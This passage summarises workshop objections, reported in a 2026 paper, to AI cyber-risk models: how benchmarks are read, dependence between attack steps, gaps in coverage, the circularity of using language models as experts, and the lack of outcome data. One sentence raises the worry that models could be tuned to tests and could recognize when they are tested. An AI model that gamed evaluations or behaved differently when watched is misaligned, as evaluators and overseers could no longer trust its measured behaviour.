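*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports objections from a workshop of 22 experts. Some of the people who built the cyber models co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. The participants regarded benchmarks as signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did. They also worried that developers could tune AI models to the tests and that the models could recognize when they were being tested.

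Another objection is that most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that helps with one step probably helps with the others. These risk models therefore tend to understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The nine cyber risk models partly avoid this because experts estimate the chance of each step given success in the one before. The experts then have to judge the dependence between steps, as analysts using THERP do. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, too many to estimate from the available data.

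They also doubt that the models cover enough ways of causing harm. Each model describes a few chosen ones, so the total is more like a lower bound, while a safety limit needs an upper bound. Using language models as experts on the risks of language models is also circular, especially where there are few data to check their estimates against.

The hardest objection to answer is the lack of outcomes to check these models against. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. The workshop's substitutes were tests of consistency, such as whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers, but a model could pass these tests and still be wrong about every probability.
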